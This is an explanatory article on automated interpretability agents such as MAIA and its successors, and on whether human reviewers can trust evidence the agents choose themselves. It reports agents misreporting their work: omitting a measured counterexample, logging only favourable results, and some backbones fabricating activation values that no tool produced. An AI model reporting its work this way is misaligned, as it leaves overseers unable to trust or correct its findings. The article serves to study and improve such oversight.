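# Evidence chosen by automated interpretability agents, and how far human reviewers can rely on it

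## What interpretability agents are and what they show a reviewer

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the insides of neural networks to find out what they have learned and why they behave as they do. An automated interpretability agent is a language model that does some of this work. It runs experiments on another model, forms a hypothesis about what one part of that model responds to, and reports it in a sentence or two with supporting examples. An accurate report may reveal problems that a good overall accuracy score can hide, such as an image classifier that relies on a person's race or gender, or one that recognises a breed of dog mainly by the snow behind it. A human reviewer has to decide whether the report is right, mostly from examples that the agent chose.

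### A unit, its exemplars and its description

A neural network is a long chain of small calculations arranged in layers. A unit is one of these calculations, a single neuron or channel. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph, each unit produces a number called its activation, and a high activation means a strong response. In an image network, a unit produces one number for each region of the picture, and researchers commonly take the largest as the activation for the whole image. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The engineers who build a network do not decide what any given unit will respond to, so researchers have to examine the network to find out.

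*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), describes one unit inside a vision model. In a large collection of photographs, the ones that activate this unit most show people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. Such images are called exemplars, inputs that illustrate what a unit responds to. Researchers often darken everything in an exemplar except the region that drove the activation, so that a viewer can see which part of the picture the unit responded to.

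A description is a sentence or short phrase for what the unit responds to. This unit could be described as "neckties", "chins" or "people dressed for a wedding". All three fit the photographs, because people who dress formally tend to have a tie and a chin in the same part of the frame. The exemplars rule out some descriptions but leave several possible, and more photographs of the same kind would not help much.

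Some units are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any one input. Researchers hope that each entry in this list, called a feature, tracks a single concept. But a feature, like a neuron, gives a number for every input, and someone still has to work out what that number tracks.

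### From looking at pictures to running experiments

At first people did nearly all of this by eye. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualised what the filters of an image network had learned and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in deeper ones. Karpathy and others then examined individual neurons in text networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Computers calculated the activations or rendered the pictures, but people had to inspect them and name what they found. This is workable for a few dozen units but impractical for a whole network, an objection that Hernandez and colleagues raise against the entire visual approach.

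An intermediate generation of programs chose each unit's name from a list. They compared the image regions where the unit responded with regions already marked with labels such as "sky", "wheel" or "dog", and picked the closest match, so they could not give a unit a name that wasn't on the list.

Hernandez and colleagues removed the list with MILAN, short for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons. MILAN starts from a fixed set of exemplars: the 15 images that produce the highest activations in the unit, each with a mask marking the regions where the activation passed a set threshold (the 99th percentile of that unit's activations). It then searches for the description *d* that scores best against this exemplar set *E*:

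$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these image regions with *d*. The second measures how likely a person would be to use *d* for any unit at all, and subtracting it penalizes vague wording. "Objects" describes almost any 15 pictures, so fitting these ones adds little to its score. The team set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.2 because at full strength the penalty also drives out ordinary words like "the" and the descriptions stop reading as English. To estimate the two probabilities, the team took about 20,000 units from seven vision models, showed each unit's exemplars to three people, and asked what the highlighted regions had in common. A captioning model trained on the resulting 60,000 answers estimates the first probability, and a small language model trained on the same text estimates the second.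 MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions for a unit and keeps the one with the highest score.

MILAN automated the writing of descriptions, but it still selected inputs by a rule that people had fixed in advance. A reviewer could look at the same 15 images that the captioning model was given.

A team at OpenAI did something similar for text in 2023, using a general-purpose language model in place of a specially trained captioner. According to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 pieces of text through a small language model, took the 20 that most strongly activated a given neuron, and had GPT-4 write a short description from them. Both methods are one-shot, meaning that a model writes its description from a fixed set of results without gathering more. If two descriptions fit the exemplars, the model has to guess between them.

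An agent can run a test instead. In 2023, MIT researchers introduced the basic approach alongside a benchmark called FIND, using a language model that could probe a black box with inputs it wrote itself. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to images. Its agent, MAIA, can retrieve the images that most activate a unit, generate new images, edit them, and measure the unit's activation on each. The language model that drives an agent is called its backbone. MAIA's was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text.

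The formal-attire unit shows why this is useful. MAIA used the top photographs to form several hypotheses (facial expressions, chins, neckties), then made synthetic images to test each one separately. In one experiment it added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the unit's response went up. The chin and face stay much the same while the tie changes, so the comparison separates the tie's effect from theirs in a way that no number of wedding photographs could. Rott Shaham and colleagues also mention putting the bow tie on a pet in one image and on a child in another, to check whether the wearer matters.

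Other groups have since built on the design with newer backbones and other targets. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) applied an agent to circuits in language models. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task, such as working out that "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Each description covers the job one component does within the task. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name the concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in images.

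### Evidence that the agent selects

The agent took over both running the experiments and choosing the evidence. Agent-selected evidence means the experiments and exemplars that the agent chose to keep and show. It can easily look like the older kind, since both give the reviewer a row of pictures with numbers beside them, but the pictures were chosen differently.

A fixed exemplar set follows a rule chosen before anyone looks at the unit, such as taking the 15 highest activations in a given collection of photographs. This rule is biased, since it shows only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour and leaves out the middle. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions they get this way are partial and potentially noisy. But a reviewer knows the bias beforehand, it is the same for every unit, and anyone with the model and the photographs can rerun the selection and get the same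 images.

An agent's own prompts and edits produce most of the inputs, so the pictures in its report depend on which possibilities it considered. Suppose the unit in the example responds as strongly to silk scarves as to bow ties. An agent that settles early on bow ties has no particular reason to generate a picture of a scarf. Its report would then show high activations for bow ties and low ones for bare necks. Every picture and number would be real, but "bow ties" would still be an incomplete description of the unit.

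The agent also largely decides when to stop. MAIA's instructions tell it to continue until it is confident in its hypothesis, and the agent judges what counts as confident. The shorter prompt in *AnyBottle* also lets the agent finish when it is confident, but after 25 rounds a further prompt tells it to conclude. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which the loop runs for a set budget of, say, five rounds and ends early only if the leading hypothesis has settled and no new counterexamples are turning up. Even there, the agent constructs the inputs that would have to produce a counterexample. A run that stops early leaves an orderly record that doesn't show whether the agent answered a question or dropped it.

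These agents also choose which results to show. MAIA selects what goes into its log. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), a successor to MAIA, can display any text or image from its experiments in any format. Haklay and colleagues' agent ends a run with a concise description and a brief summary of the key evidence. Its runs averaged 14.2 calls to experimental tools over 4.5 rounds of work, so a brief summary has to leave out most of that work, and the agent decides what to include.

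Agent-selected evidence can be better than a fixed set. A face with and without a bow tie is better evidence about that unit than the top 15 photographs, and a good human experimenter would also choose what to test and leave dull results out of the write-up. But the reviewer can't conclude much from what is missing. With a fixed set, the lack of scarves among the top 15 is informative if the photograph collection contained scarves. In an agent's report, it may only mean that the agent never tested one. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn MAIA's users: "Absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". They add that MAIA augments human oversight without replacing it, and that people still have to catch its mistakes.

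### Two questions for the reviewer

That last requirement raises two separate questions: whether the descriptions are accurate, and whether a reviewer can recognize an inaccurate one from what the agent shows.

MAIA's instructions call for a description that is both selective and complete, which suggests that a description can be wrong in two ways. It can be too narrow, as "bow ties" is if the unit also responds to scarves. To detect this, a reviewer needs an image that falls outside the description but gets a high activation. A description can also be too broad. For example, the unit might respond to a bow tie only when there is a chin above it, and not to a bow tie lying on a table. To detect this, a reviewer needs an image that fits the description but gets a low activation. Pictures of bow ties on necks with high activations reveal neither mistake, however many there are, but they are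 the most natural images to include in a report that concludes "bow ties".

Reviewers' ability to catch errors matters more when agents make them often. If agents were nearly always right, a reviewer who approved everything would do little harm. If agents are often wrong, their output can still be useful as long as reviewers catch the errors. The harder case is an agent that errs fairly often and supplies evidence that looks equally good whether its description is right or wrong. Approval then adds no information beyond the agent's accuracy rate, but people who later use the description may reasonably assume it was checked because a human approved it.

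A reviewer could avoid much of this by ignoring the agent's selection, reading the full log and running a few new tests. That is feasible in an afternoon for one unit, but people build these agents because there are too many units to check this way. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not involved in MAIA, told MIT CSAIL that networks have hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that agents can analyse them and report digestible summaries. Sparse autoencoders, which by mid-2024 worked on models with billions of parameters, add many more features to check. At one minute each, a single reviewer would need about 333 hours, more than eight full working weeks, to check just the 20,000 or so units that Hernandez and colleagues gave their annotators. A minute is enough time to read a description and glance at some pictures, but not to design an experiment.

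Haklay and colleagues call manual evaluation impractical for automated interpretability, and they used another language model, GPT-5, to match their agent's descriptions to published ones. When a person does review a description, they will usually have just the description and the handful of exemplars that came with it, and little time to examine them.

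## How an agent designs experiments and chooses its examples

MAIA is a good agent to follow step by step because Rott Shaham and colleagues published its full instructions and the documentation for every tool it can call. Later agents also borrow heavily from its design.

A run is an exchange between a language model, here GPT-4V, and a Python interpreter. GPT-4V starts with the documentation for its tools and a prompt that sets the task, in this case to describe what one unit responds to. It writes a short program, and the interpreter runs it on the network under study and returns pictures and numbers. GPT-4V reads these, revises a numbered list of hypotheses and writes another program. The exchange continues without human intervention until GPT-4V writes a final description.

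### The functions an agent can call

The functions come in two groups, which the team named System and Tools.

The System class gives MAIA access to the network. A program specifies a model, a layer and a unit number, and can then run any list of images through that unit. For each image, it gets back the unit's activation and a copy of the image darkened outside the region that drove the response. For a separate task, the team connected the same function to an image classifier's score for a single category instead of a neuron, and instructed MAIA to look for cases that the classifier handles badly. According to MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labrador retrievers.

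Tools contains the functions for producing and recording evidence. One searches ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and returns the 15 images that activate the unit most. Another sends text prompts to an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, so MAIA can test any image it can describe. An editing function sends instructions such as "replace the dog with a cat" to the model InstructPix2Pix. A logging function stores results for later steps. Two more functions send images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which describes them without access to MAIA's hypotheses.

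The editing function can produce better evidence than the others. According to the documentation that Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote for the agent, it generates a picture from a prompt, makes a requested edit, and returns both versions. If the edit works, the two pictures differ in only one respect, so any change in activation comes from that difference. In one example from the documentation, the program edits a picture of a dog standing on grass to show it sitting, running and eating, to test whether the dog's action affects the activation.

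### One run on the formal-attire unit

MAIA often begins by requesting a unit's exemplars, as it did with the formal-attire unit. It then had to separate the effect of the necktie from that of the face and chin that appeared with it.

A program for this needs only a few lines. It has a prompt for a picture of a person's face, an edit that adds a bow tie, a call that runs both pictures through the unit, and a call to the log.

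MIT CSAIL reports that adding a bow tie raised the response, but one pair of pictures doesn't show why. The tie also added a dark shape under a face, a piece of shiny fabric and a hint of formal dress, and any of these could have caused the increase. To tell them apart, MAIA would need more pairs, such as ones with a scarf or a plain black collar in place of the tie. Its pictures of bow ties on a pet and on a child vary only the wearer, so they don't show whether other things worn at the neck would also raise the response.

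MAIA may well have run such tests. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn on the project's website that the experiments shown there are excerpts and that MAIA often runs many more before it reaches a conclusion. They provide the full logs in a separate browser. The published example therefore shows only the experiments that the researchers selected from those MAIA chose to run.

### Where selection enters

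Selection starts before MAIA writes any code. Its task is to describe the concepts that "maximally activate" the unit, and the exemplar function returns only the 15 images with the strongest responses, the top 0.03% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. If the unit responded at half strength to every turtleneck in the set, no turtleneck would appear. The 15 images show the unit's most extreme behaviour, although the documentation describes the function as one that "represents the typical behavior of the neuron on real images". MAIA has no function that returns a sample chosen at random or from the middle of the range, and an agent that trusts its documentation has little reason to seek one.

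MAIA then writes its own test images to test its hypotheses. To keep the hypotheses varied, the team instructs MAIA to list several, make some general and some very specific, allow for units that respond to unrelated things, and test every one. This helps, but MAIA still starts the list from the exemplars. If the unit also responds to butterflies, whose open wings look something like a bow tie, but butterfly photographs score slightly lower than the 15 best portraits, MAIA would probably never list butterflies.

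MAIA's prompt includes the instruction "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." This makes some sense as a way to find the strongest response, but taken literally, it blocks the corrections that matter most to a reviewer. A low activation for a bow tie on a table, or a silk scarf that only equals the bow tie's activation, would show that the description is wrong, but MAIA could not revise its hypotheses because neither result exceeds the previous best. Other instructions in the prompt conflict with this rule, because MAIA must also draw conclusions after each experiment and prove or disprove all its hypotheses before finishing. It is hard to know from the prompt alone how GPT-4V reconciles these instructions.

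MAIA also decides when to stop experimenting. The prompt requires it to be confident and to have proof from multiple experiments, but "multiple" could mean two. After MAIA requests the exemplars, the log can include a reminder to keep experimenting until a generated image activates the unit above a threshold. Such an image is a fair sign that MAIA has found something the unit responds to, but it doesn't show whether the description is too broad or too narrow. The eight interpretability researchers who used the same tools and prompt took a median of 7 interactions per unit, and as many as 39 on harder units.

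MAIA must end every experiment by calling a logging function, but the agent supplies the images, activations, titles and notes that the function stores. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that they "let it choose what to log", and give "data that clearly supports or refutes a particular hypothesis" as an example. By that standard, a clear counterexample belongs in the log, but a muddled result, such as a picture that half fits the description or activates the unit moderately, does not. Muddled results are often the first sign that a description is too broad or too narrow.

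The choice of which results to log affects the agent as well as the reviewer, because "unlogged results will be unavailable" to later experiments, according to the documentation. If MAIA doesn't log an odd result at the third step, it can't base a new hypothesis on that result at the sixth. The documentation's worked examples of the logging function all store every image from the experiment, so an agent that copies them will keep nearly everything. But its examples of the other functions return their results without logging them, although the prompt requires a log entry for each experiment. The design allows MAIA to drop results, but that doesn't show that it often does. A reviewer with the full transcript could compare the prompts in each program with the logged results to see what is missing.

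The agent's last choice is what to include in its write-up. MAIA's final output has a longer description and a short label, for which the prompt gives examples such as "grass surrounding animals" and "wheels on cars". If the unit responds to several unrelated things, MAIA should list them all, joined by "OR". The format has no place for images, activations, rejected hypotheses or known exceptions. MAIA draws the label from the hypotheses it is most confident in, so the output omits any it was less sure of at the end. A person who reads only the output can't tell whether a description survived ten attempts to disprove it or MAIA adopted it after two.

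### The underwater image

In one run shown by Rott Shaham and colleagues, MAIA generated a single underwater image that activated the unit more strongly than the exemplars had, then stopped testing and wrote an overly specific description. They report that MAIA sometimes does this when a generated image outperforms the exemplars. It treats that one image as representative of the unit's behavior and doesn't check whether a more general description would fit.

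The inference is poor because an underwater scene also has a blue cast, soft light, low contrast and perhaps a large object in the centre, and any of these could have raised the activation. The natural next experiment was to show the same subject on dry land, which would have taken one more program. If the activation had stayed high, that would have meant the water was irrelevant.

The team calls this confirmation bias, although that may not be the best label. MIT CSAIL lists two separate failings of MAIA, which sometimes wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis and sometimes draws premature conclusions from minimal evidence. The underwater run looks more like the second, since the agent seems to have followed a new result too quickly rather than clung to an old idea. The two failings need different fixes. The agent needs a reason to consider other hypotheses in the first case and a rule against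 drawing conclusions from one image in the second.

It is also roughly what the instructions encourage, although the team doesn't draw this connection. An image that produces a higher activation than all earlier ones permits MAIA to update its hypotheses, and would also stop the reminder to keep experimenting.

To a reviewer, this run could look better than most. It has a vivid picture with a higher activation than any real photograph, and a precise description that matches it. The run contains no image that fits the description but scores low, because MAIA never made one. Only one image supports the claim that the unit is specific to this kind of scene, and a reviewer would notice that only if the report gave the number of different images behind each part of the description.

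### When the picture is not what the agent asked for

MAIA's experiments also depend on image models that don't always follow its prompts. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion has difficulty matching attributes to objects, so a prompt for a red hat and a blue scarf may produce a blue hat. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with edits that depend on where things are in the picture, and with unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase. These errors sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong prediction. Deletions are a known weakness, so the documentation tells MAIA to avoid words like "remove" and to request a replacement instead, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. The team reports that occasional failures still occur.

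A failed image edit can lead MAIA to reject a correct hypothesis. Suppose a unit responds to bow ties, and MAIA tells an editor to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt. If the editor leaves the bow tie in, the activation stays high, and unless MAIA checks the picture, it will conclude that the unit doesn't need a bow tie. An image generator can cause the opposite problem by leaving out the bow tie, which produces a low activation under the title "man in a bow tie".

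A reviewer can easily repeat this error, because the log stores each generated image under the prompt that MAIA wrote for it. A reviewer who skims the titles and numbers sees only what MAIA requested, and has to look at the images to find out what the unit received.

Image tools are often least reliable on the most informative tests. To find out which of two features drives a unit, an agent has to separate features that normally appear together, and pictures that do this are almost always unusual. A person can wear a bow tie without a shirt, or a bow tie can sit on a vase, but training collections for image models contain few such pictures. The tools can still make some unusual edits, such as a published one that adds antelope horns to a horse. MAIA's descriptions improved when the team replaced Stable Diffusion with a newer generator, DALL-E 3, and the team suggests that the quality of the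 tools may limit the agent more than its skill in using them.

### An illustration: 12 matches out of 15

The following numbers are invented to show how misleading a selection of real results could be.

Suppose a unit responds strongly to many kinds of image, and its description, "bow ties", fits only 1 in 5 of those images. If a reviewer sees 15 strongly activating images picked at random, about 3 will have a bow tie, so the reviewer should reject the description at a glance.

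Now suppose an agent produces 60 strongly activating images of the same mixture. About 12 of them will have a bow tie. The agent has room for 15 in its report and keeps the ones that support its description best, so it shows all 12 and adds 3 others. The reviewer sees 12 matches out of 15, or 80%, and would probably approve. If the 15 had been a random choice, the chance of seeing 12 or more matches would be

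$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{15-k} \approx 0.000001$$

which is about once in a million. The agent manages it slightly more than half the time, because 12 is the average number of matches in a batch of 60. In about four batches out of five it will have at least 10.

The report omits that the 15 came from 60. Nothing in it is false, and the reviewer's arithmetic would be correct for a random sample. If the report included that total, the reviewer would at least know to ask about the other 45.

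The illustration goes further than the evidence on MAIA, since nothing shows that MAIA throws away three quarters of its results. But it also understates the problem by assuming that the 60 images are a fair mixture of what the unit responds to. An agent that writes its own prompts doesn't produce a fair mixture. If the leading hypothesis is "bow ties" and 50 of the 60 prompts ask for bow ties, most of the strongly activating images will have bow ties in them, even if bow ties are a small part of what the unit responds to. Logging every result and showing a random 15 would solve the problem of discarded results, but the reviewer would still see mostly matches, because the log can't include images the agent never made.

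### What later agents changed

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduced SAIA, the successor to MAIA. SAIA studies a whole model's score for an object and looks for features that the score depends on when it shouldn't, such as flowers in a model that is supposed to recognise vases. Its six actions are close to MAIA's. It can query the model, retrieve the highest-scoring images from a fixed dataset, generate images, edit them, summarise what several images share, and display results in a notebook that stays available throughout the run. Like MAIA, SAIA decides what to display and when it has reached a conclusion. Unlike MAIA, it must then score the conclusion on freshly generated images and return to experimenting if the score is poor.

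OpenMAIA (2025) is an open-source version of MAIA. *AnyBottle* used it in October 2026 to name the concepts in a small image classifier, and published the prompts. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run locally. It also used newer image models, FLUX.1-dev to generate images and FLUX.1-Kontext-dev to edit them.

| | MAIA | SAIA | OpenMAIA, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | GPT-4V | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
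| Real images to start from | 15 highest activations, on request | Highest-scoring images, on request | Text summary of the top 4; images on request |
| Who decides to conclude | The agent, when confident | The agent, subject to a self-scored test | The agent, when confident |
| Upper limit | None in the prompt | 10 rounds, each a cycle of tests and scoring | 25 rounds, each one reply from the agent |
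| Record of results | Log that the agent fills in | Notebook that the agent fills in | Display that the agent fills in |
| Final output | Description and label | Description of the feature the model relies on | Description, label and confidence score |

Under OpenMAIA's prompts, the agent should run smaller experiments, with 1 to 3 prompts or edits per program. According to the user prompt, it should also keep generated prompts "specific and very few". At three prompts a round, a run that used all 25 rounds would test about 75 prompts, so the 60 images in the illustration are near the maximum for such a run. Most runs will presumably be shorter, because the agent's instructions include "When confident, stop writing code". Small experiments take less compute and are easier to follow, but each one compares fewer alternatives, and an agent that sees two good results in a row may become confident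 early.

The agent can also skip experiments and "provide the final answer if the exemplar evidence is already decisive", which it judges for itself. The result is then a one-shot description from a system with a reputation for testing its claims. The exemplar evidence is also thin. The images were too large for the model's 32,000-token context, so the opening message contains only the four highest activations and a written summary of the four images, produced by the same Qwen model in a separate role. If the summary omits, for example, a chin that appears above every bow tie, the agent has no evidence of the chin unless it goes back to the images.

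Another passage warns the agent that the dogs, cats and grass in the tool documentation only show how to use the tools and are never evidence about the unit. Presumably the team had seen these examples turn up in descriptions, though they don't say so. MAIA's original documentation also has many examples of dogs standing on grass, and its prompt gives "dogs running on the grass" as an example of a good description. An agent with no better idea may well take its first hypothesis from these examples.

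Other changes in the *AnyBottle* prompt should improve the evidence. It treats a label such as "dog" as a first guess and asks the agent to work out whether the unit depends on shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the background. It suggests tests such as recolouring an exemplar, or swapping the texture while keeping the outline. Anything the unit doesn't need should be "explicitly ruled out in your hypothesis list, not just omitted". This addresses a weakness of MAIA's format, because a reviewer can't tell from a bare label whether colour was tested and ruled out. The agent also has to finish with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a sentence explaining it, which should cover how many exemplars fit and whether experiments confirmed the hypothesis or the agent relied on exemplars alone. That sentence could alert a reviewer to an untested description. The score is the agent's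 opinion of its own work, and an agent in the position of MAIA with its underwater image might well give a high one.

If the agent has not finished after 25 rounds, a last prompt asks for a description and for labels from the hypotheses it is "most confident in after running all experiments". This prompt, which comes from OpenMAIA, has no option for "unresolved". An agent still undecided between two hypotheses has to pick one or join them with "OR", and its answer looks much like one reached confidently in round 6. The report would be clearer if it included the round in which the agent stopped and whether it chose to stop. *AnyBottle* treats the resulting names as a first pass that a person should still check, and considers this feasible because its classifiers need few enough concepts, often a few dozen.

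## How the developers tested the descriptions

Nobody knows the right description of a unit in a real network, so MAIA's developers built artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew in advance, and checked whether the agent's descriptions predicted activations on new images. They also gave the agent a practical task with a measurable outcome. In all of these tests, they graded the agent's final description or decision, not the exemplars and activations it offered in support.

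### Functions with known answers

The earliest results come from the text-only agent that preceded MAIA. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 2,300 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one does from its outputs alone. Of these, 1,000 take numbers (a straight line with noise added, for example) and 1,000 take strings (reverse the word, then replace a letter). The other 275 imitate parts of a neural network, using the language model Vicuna-13B, which follows instructions that the agent can't see. In 200 of them, Vicuna scores how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or to either of two hidden concepts. In the other 75, it applies a fact, such as matching a country to its capital.

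In one published run, an agent built on GPT-4 tested a function whose hidden concept was road transport. The agent tried everyday words first, and "car" scored 0.98 while "cat", "tree" and "house" scored almost nothing. Among other vehicles, "bus" scored 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95, "bicycle" 0.41 and "train" 0.13, with "boat" and "airplane" near zero. The agent concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". Trains are ground transportation, so the agent had already measured a counterexample to its description. Its write-up lists cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters as high-scoring examples and helicopters, submarines and spaceships as low-scoring ones, but leaves out the train. A reviewer with only the write-up has no reason to doubt the description, though one with the whole exchange could correct it in a few seconds.

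The team scored the agents in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the agent also had to write code that reproduced the function. Numeric code passed if its mean squared error was less than 10% of the function's mean square, and string code had to match the true output exactly. For descriptions in words, a second language model was given the description and three examples, only one of them from the function, and had to pick the one that fit. It did this ten times per function, and guessing would score about 0.33. When people did the same task on a sample of functions, their scores closely tracked the model's.

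| Type of function | Test | GPT-4 agent alone | GPT-4 one-shot, from exemplars | GPT-4 agent, starting from exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | – | – |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | – | – |
| Strings | Pick the example | 0.82 | – | – |
| Hidden concepts | Pick the example | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts | Pick the example | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the GPT-4 agent, the best they tested, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions overall. Of the developers' results, this is the closest to the error rate a reviewer would want to know, but it depends heavily on how strict the test is. On the same string functions, the agent scored 0.23 when its code had to be exactly right and 0.82 when its description only had to be good enough to pick the right example out of three.

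The agent was worst at finding exceptions. Fifty of the fact functions have one, such as a function that returns a country's capital but returns "undefined" for anywhere in South America. The agent almost always missed the exception and wrote nearly the same description as for the function without it. This barely lowered its scores, because only 2 of the 10 test examples come from the exceptional region, and it even scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on those without. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, quotes Rott Shaham as saying that the agents overlook fine detail where a function behaves irregularly, probably because they sample too little there. An agent that tries France, Japan and Kenya gets three capitals back and has no sign that Peru would be different.

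In another published run, the agent sampled well but got the description wrong. The function returns 9.7 for low numbers and 0.7 for high ones, with the drop at about 5.7. The agent tested every whole number from -50 to 50 and measured 9.7 at 0, 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported a drop between -6 and 0. Its code returns 0.7 at 0, where the agent had measured 9.7. The code would pass the benchmark because it is right almost everywhere else between -128 and 128, which keeps its error to about 0.04 by the benchmark's formula.

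The one-shot results in the table cast some doubt on the idea that an agent should choose its own evidence. On hidden concepts, GPT-4 scored 0.89 when it read ten supplied words and their outputs, but 0.56 when it chose the words itself. Agents tend to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which give no clue when the concept is arachnology or the *New York Times*. The comparison favors the one-shot baseline, because two of the ten words always came from a list written by people who knew the answer. Running experiments after reading the supplied words did not improve the score on hidden concepts, but it raised the score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92. On real networks, the nearest equivalent to the supplied words is the set of photographs that most strongly activate a unit, which MAIA can request.

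Llama 2, an open model from Meta and one of the weaker backbones, often made up outputs instead of running the function. Given a function whose concept was journalism, it reported 0.8 for "dog" and 0.4 for "tree" without having tested either. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw the same problem when they tried Gemini 1.0 Pro as MAIA's backbone. It reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat on the grass that no tool had generated. Their main results use GPT-4V, which they found considerably better. With any backbone, though, a reviewer should take activations from the interpreter's output and never from the agent's prose, since this precaution takes little effort.

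Schwettmann and colleagues say FIND tests abilities that are necessary but not sufficient, since it doesn't measure whether an agent can produce useful findings about a real model.

### Predicting activations on new images

For real units, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested whether a description predicts which new images will activate the unit. They took 100 units from each of three image networks: ResNet-152, which classifies photographs; DINO, which learned from photographs without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. MAIA and two one-shot methods, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, each described all 300. The eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools described a random quarter of the units, one researcher per unit.

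GPT-4 reads a description of a unit, such as "intricate masks", and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit ("a Venetian mask") and seven for unrelated images ("a red bus"). It does this for the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, which gives a pool of 42 prompts for a unit that all three described. A separate copy of GPT-4 then takes one description at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the team records the unit's average activation on each group. If the description is good, the images that fit it best should activate the unit much more than those that fit it least.

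Pooling the prompts makes it harder for an incomplete description to pass the test. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and MILAN's description mentions only trains but MAIA's mentions dogs. The pool then contains dog prompts, GPT-4 may pick them as neutral for "trains", and their high activations would count against MILAN's description. But if all three descriptions miss something, no prompt for it enters the pool, and all three look better than they are. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between the methods, and that it is informative only if the descriptions lead to relevant prompts.

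In the table, each cell has the average activation on matching images, then on neutral ones.

| Network | Experts | MAIA (GPT-4V) | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 2.99 / 1.42 |
| DINO | 2.75 / -0.55 | 1.93 / -0.22 | 0.44 / -0.20 | 1.03 / -0.32 |
| CLIP | 3.29 / 1.89 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 2.79 / 1.74 |

Three of the DINO figures differ from the averages that Rott Shaham and colleagues report, which don't agree with their own layer-by-layer results. They report a neutral average of 0.54 for MAIA, but its six layers, weighted by the number of units in each, give about -0.22. For the experts they report 1.97 and -0.23, but the layers give about 2.75 and -0.55. The difference between 1.97 and 2.75 affects the conclusion, because MAIA's 1.93 looks like a tie with the lower figure but is well behind the higher one.

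The team reports that MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks and is often on par with the experts. The first claim holds, but the second really holds only for CLIP. Raw averages also give more weight to units with large activations, so the team repeated the calculation for ResNet and CLIP after dividing each unit's activations by that unit's 95th percentile. On ResNet, matching images then averaged 1.51 for MILAN, 1.63 for MAIA and 2.34 for the experts, so MAIA was much closer to MILAN, the one-shot baseline, than to the experts, who used the same tools as MAIA.

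Nearly all of MAIA's lead over MILAN on ResNet comes from the 30 units in the last block of layers, where it scored 7.10 against 5.41. On the other 70 units the two were level. In res.3, the second-to-last block, both scored 1.28 on matching images while the experts scored 2.59. This gap is weak evidence that people found something the agent missed, because the experts described only about 6 of the 25 units there, and one or two strongly responding units could produce the difference.

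CLIP-Dissect is a stronger competitor than MILAN. It also scored 7.10 on the last block of ResNet, without running any experiments. Across all of ResNet, its matching images scored 2.23 higher than its neutral ones, compared with a gap of 2.17 for MAIA. On CLIP, the gaps were 1.81 for CLIP-Dissect and 1.66 for MAIA. MAIA did far better on DINO, with a gap of 2.15 against 0.64. So on this measure, the evidence that experiments improve on the best one-shot method comes from one network out of three.

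In several early layers, the descriptions predicted almost nothing. MAIA's matching images averaged 0.78 in ResNet's first block, and its neutral images averaged 0.69. In CLIP's first block the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, and in DINO's third layer the neutral images scored slightly higher. The experts had the same trouble. In ResNet's first block, their neutral images averaged 0.64 and their matching images 0.46. ResNet's very first layer, which comes before its blocks, was an exception. MAIA's matching images averaged 7.28 there and its neutral images 3.53, and the other methods and the experts had similar gaps. Early units tend to respond to things like edges, which a prompt for a picture of an object doesn't control, though that doesn't explain the exception. MAIA described the units in the weak layers in its usual format, without warning that the descriptions had almost no predictive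 value.

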